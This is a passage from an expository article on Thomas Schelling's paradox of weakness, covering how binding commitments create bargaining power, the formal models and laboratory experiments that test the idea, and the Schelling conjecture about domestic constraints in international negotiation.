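# Schelling's paradox of weakness: how binding oneself brings bargaining power

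## Schelling's argument and its conditions

Schelling's paradox of weakness is the claim that a negotiator who cannot give way may get a better deal than one who can. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) set it out in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) and reprinted the essay as the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling thought that the apparent advantages of freedom to act, full authority and ample resources could each be a handicap, because pressure works only on a negotiator who is able to concede.

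The idea came out of fairly ordinary negotiations. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short recollection from 1993, Schelling wrote that he thought of it in graduate school and then saw it confirmed during five years of work on the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Western Europe after the Second World War. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, also traces the 1956 essay to talks over foreign aid. Schelling's work on nuclear strategy, for which many people remember him, came later. He greatly influenced game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, recalls that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, two of the field's founders, credited Schelling with first pointing out how much the ability to make firm commitments matters.

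### Why nothing fixes the price

In Schelling's example of a house sale, the buyer would pay up to $20,000 rather than go without the house. Schelling gives no figure for the seller, so suppose she would accept as little as $15,000 rather than keep it. These are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept rather than walk away. The bargaining range is the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal, here every price between $15,000 and $20,000.

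Facts about the house and the two people's wealth set the ends of the range but don't determine the price within it. If the buyer offers $17,000 and declares that he will go no higher, the seller has no reason to believe him, because she knows he would pay $17,500 rather than lose the house. But he also knows that she would take $16,500 rather than lose the sale. At any price in the range, at least one of them would accept a worse one if pressed, and the other knows it. Each will concede only if they believe the other won't, and that belief rests on a guess about what the other believes.

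Schelling explained bargaining power through tactics, especially those in which a bargainer voluntarily and irreversibly gives up the freedom to choose. He argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

### The bet on the house

Suppose the buyer wants to convince the seller that he will not pay more than $16,000. She may not believe him if he just says so, because she knows what the house is worth to him. Schelling advises him to make the statement true, since a true statement is easier to prove than a false one.

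A buyer who likes the house because it is near his business could do this by moving the business, but that would be foolish. The house would then really be worth only $16,000 to him, so he would gain nothing by buying it at that price.

The clever way is for the buyer to make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for the house, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 including the forfeit, for a house worth $20,000 to him. He would refuse, and the seller can work this out as easily as he can, so the bargaining range shrinks to between $15,000 and $16,000. Unlike moving the business, the bet costs the buyer nothing if it works, because the penalty applies only to the deals he wants to rule out.

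The bet binds the buyer only if the forfeit is large enough. A buyer who values the house at V and has bet F will still accept a price P above his limit whenever P + F is less than V. If the house is worth $20,000 to him and the forfeit is $3,000, he will accept any price below $17,000. The seller can therefore hold out for nearly $17,000, and the buyer, who also loses the bet, spends almost $20,000 in total. He might have done better without the bet. To rule out every price above his $16,000 limit, he needs a forfeit of at least $4,000, the difference between that limit and what the house is worth to him. Schelling makes the general point later in the book that a person who arranges a penalty too small to change his own behavior only imposes a loss on himself.

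A commitment is a step that removes one's option to concede or makes conceding worse than having no deal. A $5,000 bet against conceding qualifies, but a $3,000 bet does not, because conceding and losing the bet would still be better than having no deal.

Even the larger bet can fail to bind the buyer. The third party collects only if the buyer pays more than $16,000, which he will not do. The seller can therefore offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, warning that she will otherwise sell at $16,000 and the third party will get nothing. It is in the third party's interest to accept. Once he does, the buyer can again pay up to $20,000, which restores the original range. Schelling explains that the forfeit would transfer money without destroying any, so the three people together can always agree to cancel it.

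### Three kinds of weakness

The buyer chose his weakness. He could also have bound himself by staking his reputation, declaring his limit so publicly that exceeding it would bring an intolerable loss of face. Governments do something similar when their public statements before a conference stir up opinion at home against any concession.

A negotiator can also be bound by a lack of authority. In one version of the house example, the buyer is an agent whose board of directors has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. He may think $18,000 a fair price, but he cannot offer it. Schelling saw the same structure in American tariff and aid negotiations. If a president's negotiators have a free hand, they may end up conceding disputed points, because their partners expect them to concede rather than break off talks. If a statute fixes their position and Congress clearly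 will not reconvene in time to change it, the position holds. A narrow mandate also gives some protection from threats, because negotiators instructed to discuss only the tariffs on cheese and automobiles cannot bargain over a threat to raise a third tariff.

Union leaders fall somewhere between the two. Suppose they plan to insist on $2 an hour and expect management to counter with $1.60. Before the talks, they persuade the members that the company can afford $2, and perhaps even that a negotiator who gets much less is incompetent. The leaders then cannot settle low without losing control of the union or their jobs. Management faces a real limit, even though the leaders created it themselves.

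A party that has neither made a commitment nor received a restrictive mandate can still gain bargaining power if it simply cannot do what the other side wants. A government that cannot collect taxes or control its balance of payments may receive aid that a better-run government would not. Schelling also gives the example of a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, because a person in that state may not be able to stop himself. Incapacity can be deliberate, as when a party spends its annual budget so early in the year that the need for more money becomes irresistible. Schelling calls this "coercive deficiency", a term he borrows from the economist Arthur Smithies.

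Many weaknesses do not help a bargainer, the obvious example being a desperate need for the deal. If the buyer's lease runs out tomorrow and he would now pay $22,000, his reservation price has risen and the bargaining range has widened in the seller's favour. The bet lowered his top price, and the board took away his power to go higher. Need has the opposite effect, so negotiators hide it. Schelling remarks that people hesitate even to propose a bargain for fear of seeming too eager.

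An insolvent government can have bargaining power even though it needs the money desperately, because its collapse would harm the donor. A bankrupt whose ruin would hurt nobody else has no such power. In a 2005 press release quoted by History News Network, the Nobel committee credited Schelling with showing that a party can gain by overtly worsening its own options. This works only if the party worsens the particular options that the other side was counting on.

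### Bluffs, threats and promises

A bluffing buyer lies about the facts, for example by understating his income or misrepresenting the size of his family. A buyer with a bet doesn't need to lie, because he can show the seller the contract. Schelling also describes a case between these two, in which the seller knows that the buyer would pay $20,000 if he had to, but the buyer says he has firmly resolved to stop at $16,000. If she gives in, it is unclear whether he fooled her. He may have meant what he said, but only because he expected her to give in, or he may have had no idea what he would do if she refused. The bet removes that doubt for both of them.

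A simple commitment settles what one will do, which amounts to moving first, whereas a threat is conditional and settles how one will respond to the other side's move. In Schelling's usage, a threat must also be a response that the threatener would rather not carry out when the time came, such as a ruinous strike over a few cents an hour. (If he would want to carry it out anyway, like a householder who says he will call the police on a trespasser, Schelling prefers the word "warning".) Every serious threat therefore needs a commitment behind it. A man who threatens to blow up himself and his companion if the companion does not shut the window will fail unless he has somehow left himself no choice.

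A promise binds a person to the other party in the bargain, who can normally release him from it. The house buyer's bet would be useless if he made it with the seller, who would release him at once and ask for more money. Promises are useful for getting someone to rely on conduct he cannot control. Schelling's example is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued. Firms do not want to be sued, but few people would lend to a firm they could not take to court. He also imagines a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly swear to keep quiet. Neither can find a way to make the oath binding, so the kidnapper cannot safely let him go.

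In practice, threats and promises can go together. A government that wants spies to give themselves up may have to both threaten relentless pursuit and promise immunity, because spies who expect punishment either way have no reason to come forward.

### What has to be true

The argument has a definite logical form, although Schelling never wrote it out as a list. It needs seven premises:

1. A bargaining range exists.
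2. The binding is real: conceding is impossible, or would cost more than having no deal.
3. The other side sees the binding and understands it.
4. The other side is still free to move.
5. What the binding leaves on offer is still better for the other side than no deal.
6. The other side will take a small gain rather than refuse in anger.
7. Nobody can buy the binding out.

If all seven hold, the other side concedes. Schelling's own essay contains a failure or a countermove for every one of them.

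There may be no bargaining range even when a project is worth doing. Two neighbours each think that having a scout troop is worth eight hours of their week, but the job of scoutmaster takes ten hours and one man must do all of it, so neither will volunteer. A deal becomes possible only if the neighbour who does not take the job can compensate the one who does, for instance with five hours of gardening, which leaves each with a net gain of three hours. Without a custom of compensating people for such work, the neighbours have nothing to bargain over, and one who swears never to be scoutmaster gains nothing by it.

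Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to make a binding commitment. Most of the available methods are ambiguous or only occasionally available. Precise figures make poor commitments, because it is hard to believe that a union cannot go below $2.07½ an hour when $2.02¼ is so close. A principle such as matching the cost of living or productivity is easier to defend, but the opponent can reinterpret it. He can argue that "productivity" has several meanings, until the union's members can no longer tell whether their leaders kept their word. He can also widen the agenda and offer fringe benefits that nobody can convert into an hourly wage. Both tactics give the committed side an excuse to retreat. Schelling adds that the opponent must then avoid gloating, because a negotiator who expects his concession to look like a surrender will not make it. If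 both sides can foresee the excuse, the commitment is weaker from the start.

Visibility is the easiest condition for an opponent to undermine. Pledging one's reputation works only if an audience can observe both the opening position and the final deal, so an opponent with no audience of their own may insist on meeting in secret. An opponent can also avoid receiving messages. For example, a racketeer cannot sell protection to a shopkeeper he can never find at home. The shopkeeper should disappear before the racketeer commits himself, because if the threat is already in force, missing the message only ensures that both of them suffer.

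Schelling tests the other side's freedom to move by imagining a society in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. If buyer and seller talk face to face, whoever first names a price with those words wins. If they bargain by post, two incompatible vows may cross in the mail, and the sale fails even though both sides would have preferred some available deal to none. The countermove is therefore to commit first. Police officers did this with numbered tickets that they could not erase. An officer who wrote down the licence number before speaking to the driver could not then give in to the driver's threats.

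A bargainer can also demand too much, which Schelling counts among the standing risks of the tactic. If the buyer had committed to paying no more than $14,000, the seller would have kept her house, and they would have lost a joint gain of $5,000. The risk is greatest when neither side knows the other's reservation price, because each is then trying to discover the other's limit while fixing its own.

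The house example works so neatly partly because Schelling assumes the seller won't act out of anger, the premise he gives the least attention. He mentions only briefly that she might be "enraged" and withhold the house out of spite. At $16,000 she gains $1,000 and the buyer gains $4,000, and she knows he made the bet to get this split. Giving up $1,000 to deny him $4,000 is a mistake if she cares only about money, but experimenters have since found many people who would make that kind of choice. A known bad temper can even serve as a commitment of its own. Schelling makes a similar point about threats, noting that a show of vengefulness can make an otherwise implausible threat credible, and that this option is most readily open to people who really are vengeful.

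Schelling proposes several ways to stop the seller from buying out the buyer's commitment. The buyer can choose a third party who is hard for the seller to reach, or place bets with so many people that gathering them all would not be worth the effort. Schelling also imagines firms whose business is holding such contracts and who depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. Such a firm would refuse a seller's offer of a few hundred dollars, because releasing even one buyer would ruin its business.

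### Lebow's objection

Some critics, such as the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, reject Schelling's method itself. In *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006), Lebow accuses Schelling of reasoning in a political, cultural and ethical vacuum. He argues that people recognise a signal only in context, which depends on their history, culture and past dealings with each other. In Lebow's view, Schelling described bargaining in the language of microeconomics and from the standpoint of an American in the Cold War, though he believed his account was general. Lebow argues that this led Schelling to misread the Cuban missile crisis and the Vietnam War.

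Both of those episodes came after 1960, so that part of the charge concerns Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence* (1966) and largely doesn't apply to the bargaining essay. The essay also pays more attention to context than Lebow's phrase suggests. Schelling says there that whether the buyer can commit himself may depend on who he is, who the seller is, where they live and what the law allows. He expects a democracy and a dictatorship to differ in how far public opinion can bind them. He writes that outside the imaginary cross-my-heart society, the subject is mainly "an empirical and institutional one". The opening chapter of the 1960 book offers the theory of rational bargaining as a benchmark and leaves open whether it is a good approximation of real behaviour or a caricature. Myerson points to another part of the book, on situations with several stable outcomes, where Schelling argued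 that anything in the parties' shared history or surroundings that draws their attention to one outcome can lead them to it, which gives culture a considerable role.

Although the question is empirical, Schelling gives no method for telling in advance whether a particular audience will take a particular gesture as binding. Two of his premises, that the binding is real and that the other side understands it, depend on this. His real-world cases are also weak evidence, since he concedes that an observer can seldom tell a calculated use of the tactic from an accidental one, and he calls his account of the union leaders' motives merely plausible. Fontaine adds a limit that the house example does not show. A buyer and a seller disagree about the price but assume that they are there to negotiate. Allies arguing over aid are in much the same position, but enemies may not be, and a government that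 does not want to negotiate has little reason to care how firmly its opponent has fixed his terms.

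## When both sides can bind themselves: models and experiments

The house buyer wins because the seller has no bet of her own. When both sides can commit, they may reach a stalemate, in which incompatible commitments prevent a deal that both would have preferred to no deal. This happens to the letter-writers in Schelling's cross-my-heart society, whose binding vows cross in the post.

Schelling noticed that when commitments are sent by slow post, each side must consider that the other may have signed already, and the fear of a double commitment can stop someone from committing at all. A person who plainly cannot receive letters has an advantage, since no letter can deter him and the sale can go through only if the other side holds back. If an oath binds only the members of a cult, a member who swears to $16,000 cannot move from it, while an outsider who names $19,000 still can. Where both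 sides could stake their reputations on a public demand, they may agree to meet in secret so that neither can.

Real commitments are less dependable than this oath. They may fail, or making or breaking them may reduce a bargainer's payoff. Most of the later theory is about the effects of these imperfections.

### A game with two commitments

Suppose two sides can share a gain of 4, and each must decide whether to commit before learning what the other has done. A committed side holds firm and a flexible one yields if it has to. The payoffs, with side A's first, are:

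| | B stays flexible | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **A commits** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Let p be the probability that B commits. If A commits without knowing B's choice, it gets 3 when B is flexible and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3(1 − p). If A stays flexible, it gets 1 when B commits and 2 when B does not, for an average of p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p. Committing gives A the higher average when 3 − 3p > 2 − p, that is, when p is below one half.

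So commitment is a good choice only while it is rare. In the symmetric equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour, each commits half the time. A quarter of encounters then end in stalemate, and each side averages 1.5. Both would get 2 if both stayed flexible, but neither can bring that about alone. If A never committed, B would do best to commit every time, leaving A with 1.

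The game also has two lopsided equilibria, in which one side always commits and the other always yields. Nothing is wasted in either, but each side prefers the one in which it commits. If one side visibly commits first, the other yields, which is why being first is worth so much in the cross-my-heart society.

### What happens when commitments can be broken

In the game above, nobody can back down. In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford relaxed this assumption in a model where both sides announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each side chooses whether to stand firm or accept the other's offer. A side that accepts incurs a revoking cost, which is whatever it loses by backing down from its commitment. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, stresses that neither side knows its revoking cost when it makes its demand, and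 that the cost is the same however much it concedes. Before deciding whether to back down, each side learns its own cost but not the other's.

A union leader who names a figure in public may be in this position, unsure how angry the members will be if she accepts less. It can make sense for each side to demand a lot, hoping that the penalty for backing down will be large for itself and small for its opponent. Sometimes the penalty is large for both, and neither yields. The uncertainty produces this disagreement even if both sides are rational and right about the size of the gain.

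*A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996) removes the uncertainty by assuming that both sides know the revoking costs, which rise with the size of the concession. Under certain conditions on those costs, the model has a single equilibrium, in which the sides agree, and a side gets a larger share the faster its own revoking cost rises. The paradox of weakness therefore holds in this model even though both sides have committed themselves.

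Muthoo's result seems to depend more on the known costs than on the formula he uses to resolve incompatible demands. That formula, the Nash bargaining solution, gives the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains over no deal, and it never gives a stalemate. Dutta replaced it with a stage like Crawford's, in which each side either sticks or accepts and a stalemate is possible. He still found agreement in every equilibrium in which the sides do not randomise.

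Dutta's version also shows why a side with a high revoking cost cannot simply demand everything. Suppose the sides are dividing 100, and each loses 1 for every unit it retreats from its own demand. A demands 80, expecting B to settle for 20. But B can demand 50, which puts the two demands 30 over the total. If B then backed down, it would receive 20 and lose 30, so it prefers no deal and will stick to its demand. If A backed down, it would receive 50 and lose 30, which still leaves it 20 better off than no deal. A therefore concedes, because it demanded too much for B to gain by backing down.

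With these costs, any division giving each side between one third and two thirds can be an equilibrium. If A's cost rises to 3 per unit while B's stays at 1, A's share must lie between 60% and 80%. If both costs become very large in the same three-to-one ratio, A gets 75%. The range narrows as the costs of retreat rise, because the gap shrinks between a demand that binds its maker and one that binds the opponent.

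Stalemate becomes common again in the model in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008). Each side can try to commit at a small cost, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. When q is below 1, the only outcome that survives the analysis is that both sides try. Conflict occurs when both succeed, which has probability q². If attempts succeed 80% of the time, 64% of negotiations end in conflict.

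The game with a gain of 4 can be adapted to show why. Let a successful commitment claim the whole 4. A side that meets a committed opponent now gets nothing whether it is committed or flexible, so flexibility no longer protects it. If the opponent's attempt fails, a committed side gets 4, while a flexible side gets 2. An attempt is therefore worth its small cost as long as the opponent's attempt has a reasonable chance of failing. Committing to only half doesn't help either, because a side that expects its opponent to do so can get the other half by waiting, without the cost of an attempt.

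If attempts to commit never fail, a side gains nothing by paying to commit against an opponent who is certain to do so. This allows outcomes in which one side takes everything and the other doesn't try, and another in which both sides randomise. If both randomise in the adapted game with an attempt cost of 0.1, each side would commit 95% of the time and about 90% of encounters would end in stalemate. In *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), an earlier version, Ellingsen and Miettinen concluded that a strongly unequal authority relationship was the only alternative to costly conflict.

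That conclusion depends heavily on commitments being easy to attempt and impossible to revoke once they take hold. An extreme demand is then no harder to commit to than a moderate one, and it cannot backfire by making the opponent firmer, as it does in Dutta's model. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, found that when commitments wear off at random and negotiators can renew them, the two sides instead fight a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to give in, and reach agreement late.

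When more than two parties bargain, the voting rule can matter as much as the means of commitment. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2025) let every member of a group announce a threshold below which they will reject any proposal. Under unanimity, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if the group is small enough and commitments are likely enough to bind. Under any majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient. A plausible reason is that a majority can leave out a member who demands too much, whereas under unanimity every member can block the deal.

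### Dutta's repeated version

Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, returned to Schelling's theory with a model of repeated bargaining rounds. If neither side concedes, both make new demands in the next round, but a delayed deal is worth less to them because they are impatient. Earlier models of bargaining over time had mostly relied on factors other than commitment to settle the price, such as whose turn it was to make an offer, or a suspicion that the opponent might be irrationally stubborn. Dutta asked how far commitment alone could settle it.

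The sides always reach an efficient division, though they may waste some rounds first. In some of the equilibria with delay, they open with extreme demands and soften them gradually, which resembles real haggling more than a single exchange of commitments does. If the sides know each other well enough to talk themselves out of any plan that would leave both worse off, they agree at once.

As concession costs become very large, the only possible agreement between such familiar bargainers is the division that the economist Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977, in which the two sides' gains are in a fixed proportion. The proportion depends on how patient each side is and on the ratio of their concession costs. Schelling had said that logic could not determine the price within the bargaining range and that one had to look at tactics. Dutta answers that the tactics can determine it, provided both sides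 know what retreat would cost.

### Laboratory tests

The models assume that people care only about their own gain and will use whatever leverage they have. Most experiments that test this assumption build on the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide some money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection usually leaves both with nothing. A selfish responder would accept almost any offer, so the proposer should take nearly everything, but real responders often reject small offers.

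Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, let one player send a delegate to bargain on their behalf. The player decided in advance how the delegate's pay would depend on the money the delegate brought back. A responder could have paid the delegate only for bringing back the largest possible share, and the proposer, seeing this contract, should have given in. Poulsen (2007), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, reports that in this experiment responders without a delegate received 39.2% of the money and proposers 49.2%. When responders had a delegate whose contract the proposer could see, responders received 48.8% and proposers 39.4%.

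Yet no responder chose the contract that theory recommends. Responders rewarded delegates for bringing back more, but did not insist on the maximum. Visibility mattered, as Schelling said. Delegation lowered the responder's share when the proposer could not observe it, because proposers expected the delegate to accept tough offers. Proposers also gained from having delegates, although they could already commit by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Fershtman and Gneezy favor the explanation that the delegate served as a hostage. Responders were reluctant to reject a low offer because doing so would also have left an innocent delegate without pay.

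In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) let players commit themselves directly, without a delegate. In their experiment, 288 students in Jena played 16 rounds in pairs, with a new partner each time. Each pair had 12 euros to divide. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Some groups played an ordinary ultimatum game. In a second set of groups, the responder could first announce a binding minimum. In a third, both players announced binding minimums at the same time.

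A responder who can commit should demand 10 euros, since the proposer would get only 2 without a deal. No responder did. Their commitments averaged an estimated 6.4 euros, and by far the most common was 6, an equal split. Commitment still helped them. In the final rounds they earned over 2 euros more than responders in the ordinary game, but no more than the proposers they faced.

When both sides could commit, a proposer had no reason to, because by waiting he could see the responder's minimum and offer exactly that. Proposers committed anyway, and they too chose half. By the late rounds, nearly all commitments on both sides were 5 or 6 euros and almost every pair agreed, while disagreements continued in the ordinary ultimatum game. Two commitments cause a stalemate only if they add up to more than there is to divide, and the participants had settled on commitments that did not.

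A preference for equal shares cannot explain all of this. A responder who alone can commit has the same power as a proposer in the ordinary game, but proposers used that power much more aggressively. Chlaß and Miettinen suggest that people also respond to how good an outcome a move leaves open to them. A responder who commits to half still leaves the proposer a decent outcome, so the proposer has little to resent. This fits the data reasonably well, though other motives, such as wanting to look fair, could produce the same pattern.

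Chlaß and Miettinen also discuss an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which responders chose a minimum offer and a penalty for accepting less. Many chose a penalty too small to bind them, the same mistake as the house buyer who bets only $3,000. Proposers conceded more to responders whose commitments were binding.

Poulsen's own experiment tested something close to Schelling's point about unreachable people. Player A demanded a share of 100 points, then player B made a demand, and both got nothing if the demands came to more than 100. Before A moved, B could commit to not seeing A's demand. If B looks, B has to settle for what A has left. If A knows that B won't look, A can't exploit moving first, and an equal split is the obvious thing to aim for.

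The experiment had 254 participants in Copenhagen, spread over this game and several comparison games, and ran for 15 rounds. Poulsen and Roos (2009) report in their later analysis, *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, that fewer than 40% of B players chose ignorance at the start and more than 85% did by the end. When A could not observe the choice, so that ignorance gave no leverage, only about 18% chose it. People evidently had to learn that knowing less could help them. B players who had visibly refused to look earned 46.3 points on average, against 31.2 for those who looked, and 93% of their encounters ended in agreement, against 76%.

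Player A hardly ever retaliated, demanding more than half in only five of the 382 cases where A learned that B would not look. Since B's move led to an equal split, this is little evidence of how A would have reacted to a move that left him with a quarter. Poulsen describes another ultimatum experiment, run with Tan, that comes closer to that case. Responders fixed the smallest offer they would accept, and proposers could choose whether to see it. Many proposers chose not to look and offered half. Of those who did look, many refused to hand over most of the money even when they knew the responder would accept nothing less.

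These results leave open whether a bargainer can get more than half. Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016), in *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game*, gave their 172 participants a reason to think that one side deserved more. Each pair played two department heads dividing a salary budget. Whoever did better in a general knowledge quiz was the high performer, and participants learned that high performers had received 75% of the budget in the past. This made both 50-50 and 75-25 natural places to settle.

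In 29 pairs, the two bargained freely for up to ten minutes, and the high performer received 55% on average when they agreed. In another 29 pairs, the high performer could also stop the bargaining at any moment and make one irrevocable final offer. This raised the average to 60%, although only three high performers used the option. Opening offers barely changed, but low performers conceded 54% to the high performer in their replies, up from 45% without the threat. In the remaining 28 pairs, the high performer could only make a final offer, with no discussion. The average agreed share rose to 64%, but two pairs failed to agree, which cancelled the gain.

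The final offer moved the settlement, but almost always within the range that the participants thought defensible. Before bargaining, they had said what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair, and the leverage made little difference to their answers. High performers thought they should get about two thirds, while low performers thought high performers should get 56% to 59%. Only the high performer could commit in this experiment. If both sides had been able to commit, and each had committed to the share it considered fair, their claims would have exceeded the budget by 7% to 10% and the pairs would have ended in stalemate.

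## The Schelling conjecture: do constraints at home help a negotiator abroad?

The Schelling conjecture is the claim that domestic constraints help a negotiator abroad. It generalizes Schelling's example of American negotiators whom Congress had constrained, and the political scientist Helen Milner named it in 1997. Unlike a student in a bargaining experiment, who can accept an offer on the spot, a government's negotiator usually has to take the offer home, where a parliament, a ministry or a trade union may reject it.

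### Deals that need approval at home

Most work on the conjecture starts from Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), which describes diplomacy as a two-level game. At the first level, negotiators strike a tentative deal. At the second, each side decides separately whether to ratify it. Ratification here means any formal or informal approval that a deal needs before it takes effect. A two-thirds vote in the US Senate counts, as does the cooperation of unions in a debtor country whose government has promised austerity to the International Monetary Fund. Neither side can amend the deal at home without reopening the talks, so the choice at the second level is between this deal and no deal.

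Putnam calls all the deals that a negotiator's own side would ratify the win-set. A deal can take effect only if it lies in both sides' win-sets. Suppose countries X and Y are dividing 100, and each would ratify any deal that gives it at least 30. Y can then get anything from 30 to 70, and if the negotiators settle in the middle, Y gets 50. If Y starts to require a larger majority, and the extra voters it needs will not accept less than 50, its possible share runs from 50 to 70, with a middle of 60. But if Y goes further and requires unanimity, and its most demanding voters insist on 75, there is no deal, because X still needs 30 and the win-sets no longer overlap.

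American negotiators have often used the Senate in this way. In the talks over the Panama Canal treaty, the Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. President Carter wrote to Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would seriously threaten ratification. The other side can try to prevent this by demanding that a negotiator secure "negotiating room" at home before the talks begin. In Schelling's example of the house sale, the seller could refuse to discuss a price until the buyer's agent had obtained a wider mandate from his board.

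A small win-set also makes a negotiator's promises less reliable. A negotiator may be unable to keep a promise because ratification fails at home, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. Japan's prime minister Eisaku Sato, for example, made President Nixon a promise about textiles that he could not keep. Fear of such a failure can be enough to block cooperation. In the mid-1980s, German officials doubted that the Reagan administration could cut the US budget deficit, even if the president sincerely promised to.

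The negotiator therefore has to look both weak and reliable. Before the Bonn economic summit of 1978, American officials worked hard to convince their partners that domestic politics severely limited what Carter could promise on energy. They also had to convince them that he could keep any promise he made.

Disagreement at home can enlarge the win-set. Suppose 45% of voters favour deal A but would rather have no deal than B, another 45% favour B but would rather have no deal than A, and the remaining 10% would accept either. Each deal can then win 55% of the vote. If 90% belong to the first group instead, only A can pass. With its larger win-set, the divided country can reach agreement more easily, but its negotiator has less of an excuse for refusing B.

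### Does a smaller win-set pay?

When Y raised its threshold from 30 to 50, it ruled out only deals that were bad for Y. If a negotiation covers several issues, a ratifier may also rule out deals that her own negotiator wanted. In 1999, Thomas Hammond and Brandon Prins found that a ratifier could therefore help or hurt either negotiator, or both, as Humphreys recounts in *Strategic Ratification* (2007). The same ratifier might help a negotiator who bargains badly and hurt one who bargains well.

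Other theorists studied which conditions lead to each of these outcomes. Keisuke Iida added uncertainty about what the home side will accept. Without that uncertainty, involuntary defection could not happen, because nobody would sign a deal that was sure to fail. Jongryn Mo (1994) allowed domestic coalitions to form during the bargaining in his model, and found that a negotiator can lose when a domestic group with a veto becomes more demanding.

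Milner and Peter Rosendorff (1997) found that a moderately hawkish legislature helps a government that wants an agreement by moving the terms towards the government's ideal. A very hawkish legislature moves them past that ideal, to terms that suit the legislature better than the government. Ahmer Tarar (2005) found that constraints can help a president and harm a prime minister. In his model, a president benefits from everything the country gains, while a prime minister benefits privately from what goes to his constituency.

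Milner and Rosendorff's result separates a constraint's effect on the people who impose it from its effect on the negotiator. A constraint may improve the terms for those people without making the negotiator any better off. Strictly read, the conjecture is about whether the negotiator gains.

In most of these models, talks end when the ratifier accepts or rejects a deal, and rejection leaves the status quo in place. In Humphreys's model, talks can continue after a rejection. Two negotiators take turns making offers, and an offer takes effect only if the other negotiator and a ratifier both accept it. All three prefer any deal to none, and delay makes them all worse off. The ratifier can still reject a deal she prefers to none, because she expects a better one in the next round. On Putnam's reasoning she should make no difference, since every possible deal is in the win-set.

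An example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two negotiators are dividing a dollar, and each values a dollar in the next round at 90 cents now. The foreign negotiator goes first and offers the home side about 47 cents. Now suppose the home side also has a ratifier, who receives a tiny fraction of whatever her side gets and values a dollar in the next round at 95 cents. The foreigner has to satisfy her instead of the less patient home negotiator, so his offer rises to about 66 cents.

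Humphreys concludes that the conjecture holds for a very wide class of such games, with two exceptions. The first is when the gains are purely private. The ratifier then gets nothing from any deal, so she has no reason to hold out and doesn't affect the outcome. The second is when the negotiators are very impatient and the gains are hard to divide. Each negotiator would then accept the other's favourite deal rather than wait, but a ratifier can disrupt this and leave both worse off. In one of Humphreys's examples, the foreign negotiator wins the ratifier over by conceding something the home negotiator did not want. The home negotiator's payoff falls from 9 to 8.3 and the foreign negotiator's from 10 to 9.7.

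In the model, a negotiator gains from a ratifier who is extreme on the issue that divides the two countries but shares the negotiators' view on issues where they already agree. If the ratifier disagrees on those issues too, the other side can win her consent with concessions that are worth nothing to her own negotiator.

Humphreys and the earlier theorists are partly describing different situations. His result applies where failure would also hurt the ratifier, as it might in talks to end a civil war. A legislature that is content with the status quo can refuse a deal, and then the mixed results of Hammond and Prins apply. The results also depend on the bargaining model. *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations* (Clark, Duchesne and Meunier, 2000) reports that Milner and Rosendorff (1996) found that the conjecture holds only under quite limited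 conditions, while Clark and Duchesne (1995) found it more robust using a different model and a different assumption about who knows what.

### Leaders who speak first

A leader with a compliant legislature can still create a constraint by announcing a demand in public. Backing down then brings an audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home for retreating from a public position. Leventoğlu and Tarar modelled this in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (2005).

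Two leaders are dividing a total of 1. Each announces a demand, and then they take turns making offers. A share that arrives one round later is worth δ times as much, so δ measures patience. A leader who demanded τ and settles for a smaller share y pays an audience cost of φ(τ − y), where φ is the penalty per unit of shortfall.

In equilibrium, each leader demands the share that he would get if he made the opening offer. If the other leader opens instead, he can refuse and collect τ one round later, which is worth δτ to him now. He will accept y immediately if y − φ(τ − y) is at least δτ, that is, if y is at least τ(δ + φ)/(1 + φ). The higher his audience cost, the closer this minimum comes to his full demand. Applying the condition to both leaders gives leader 1 an opening share of

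(1 + φ₁) / (1 + δ + φ₁ + φ₂).

Suppose δ is 0.9 and each leader is equally likely to make the opening offer. If neither has audience costs, the one who opens gets 0.53 and the other 0.47, so each expects 0.50. If only leader 1 has φ = 1, he gets 0.69 when he opens. When his opponent opens, he gets 0.655 but pays an audience cost of 0.034 for falling short of his demand, so his expected payoff is about 0.66. If both have φ = 1, each gets 0.51 when he opens and 0.46, after the audience cost, when he does not, for an average of about 0.49.

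If leaders with φ = 1 can also choose to say nothing, they face these expected payoffs, with A's first:

| | B says nothing | B makes a public demand |
|---|---|---|
| **A says nothing** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.33, 0.66 |
| **A makes a public demand** | 0.66, 0.33 | 0.49, 0.49 |

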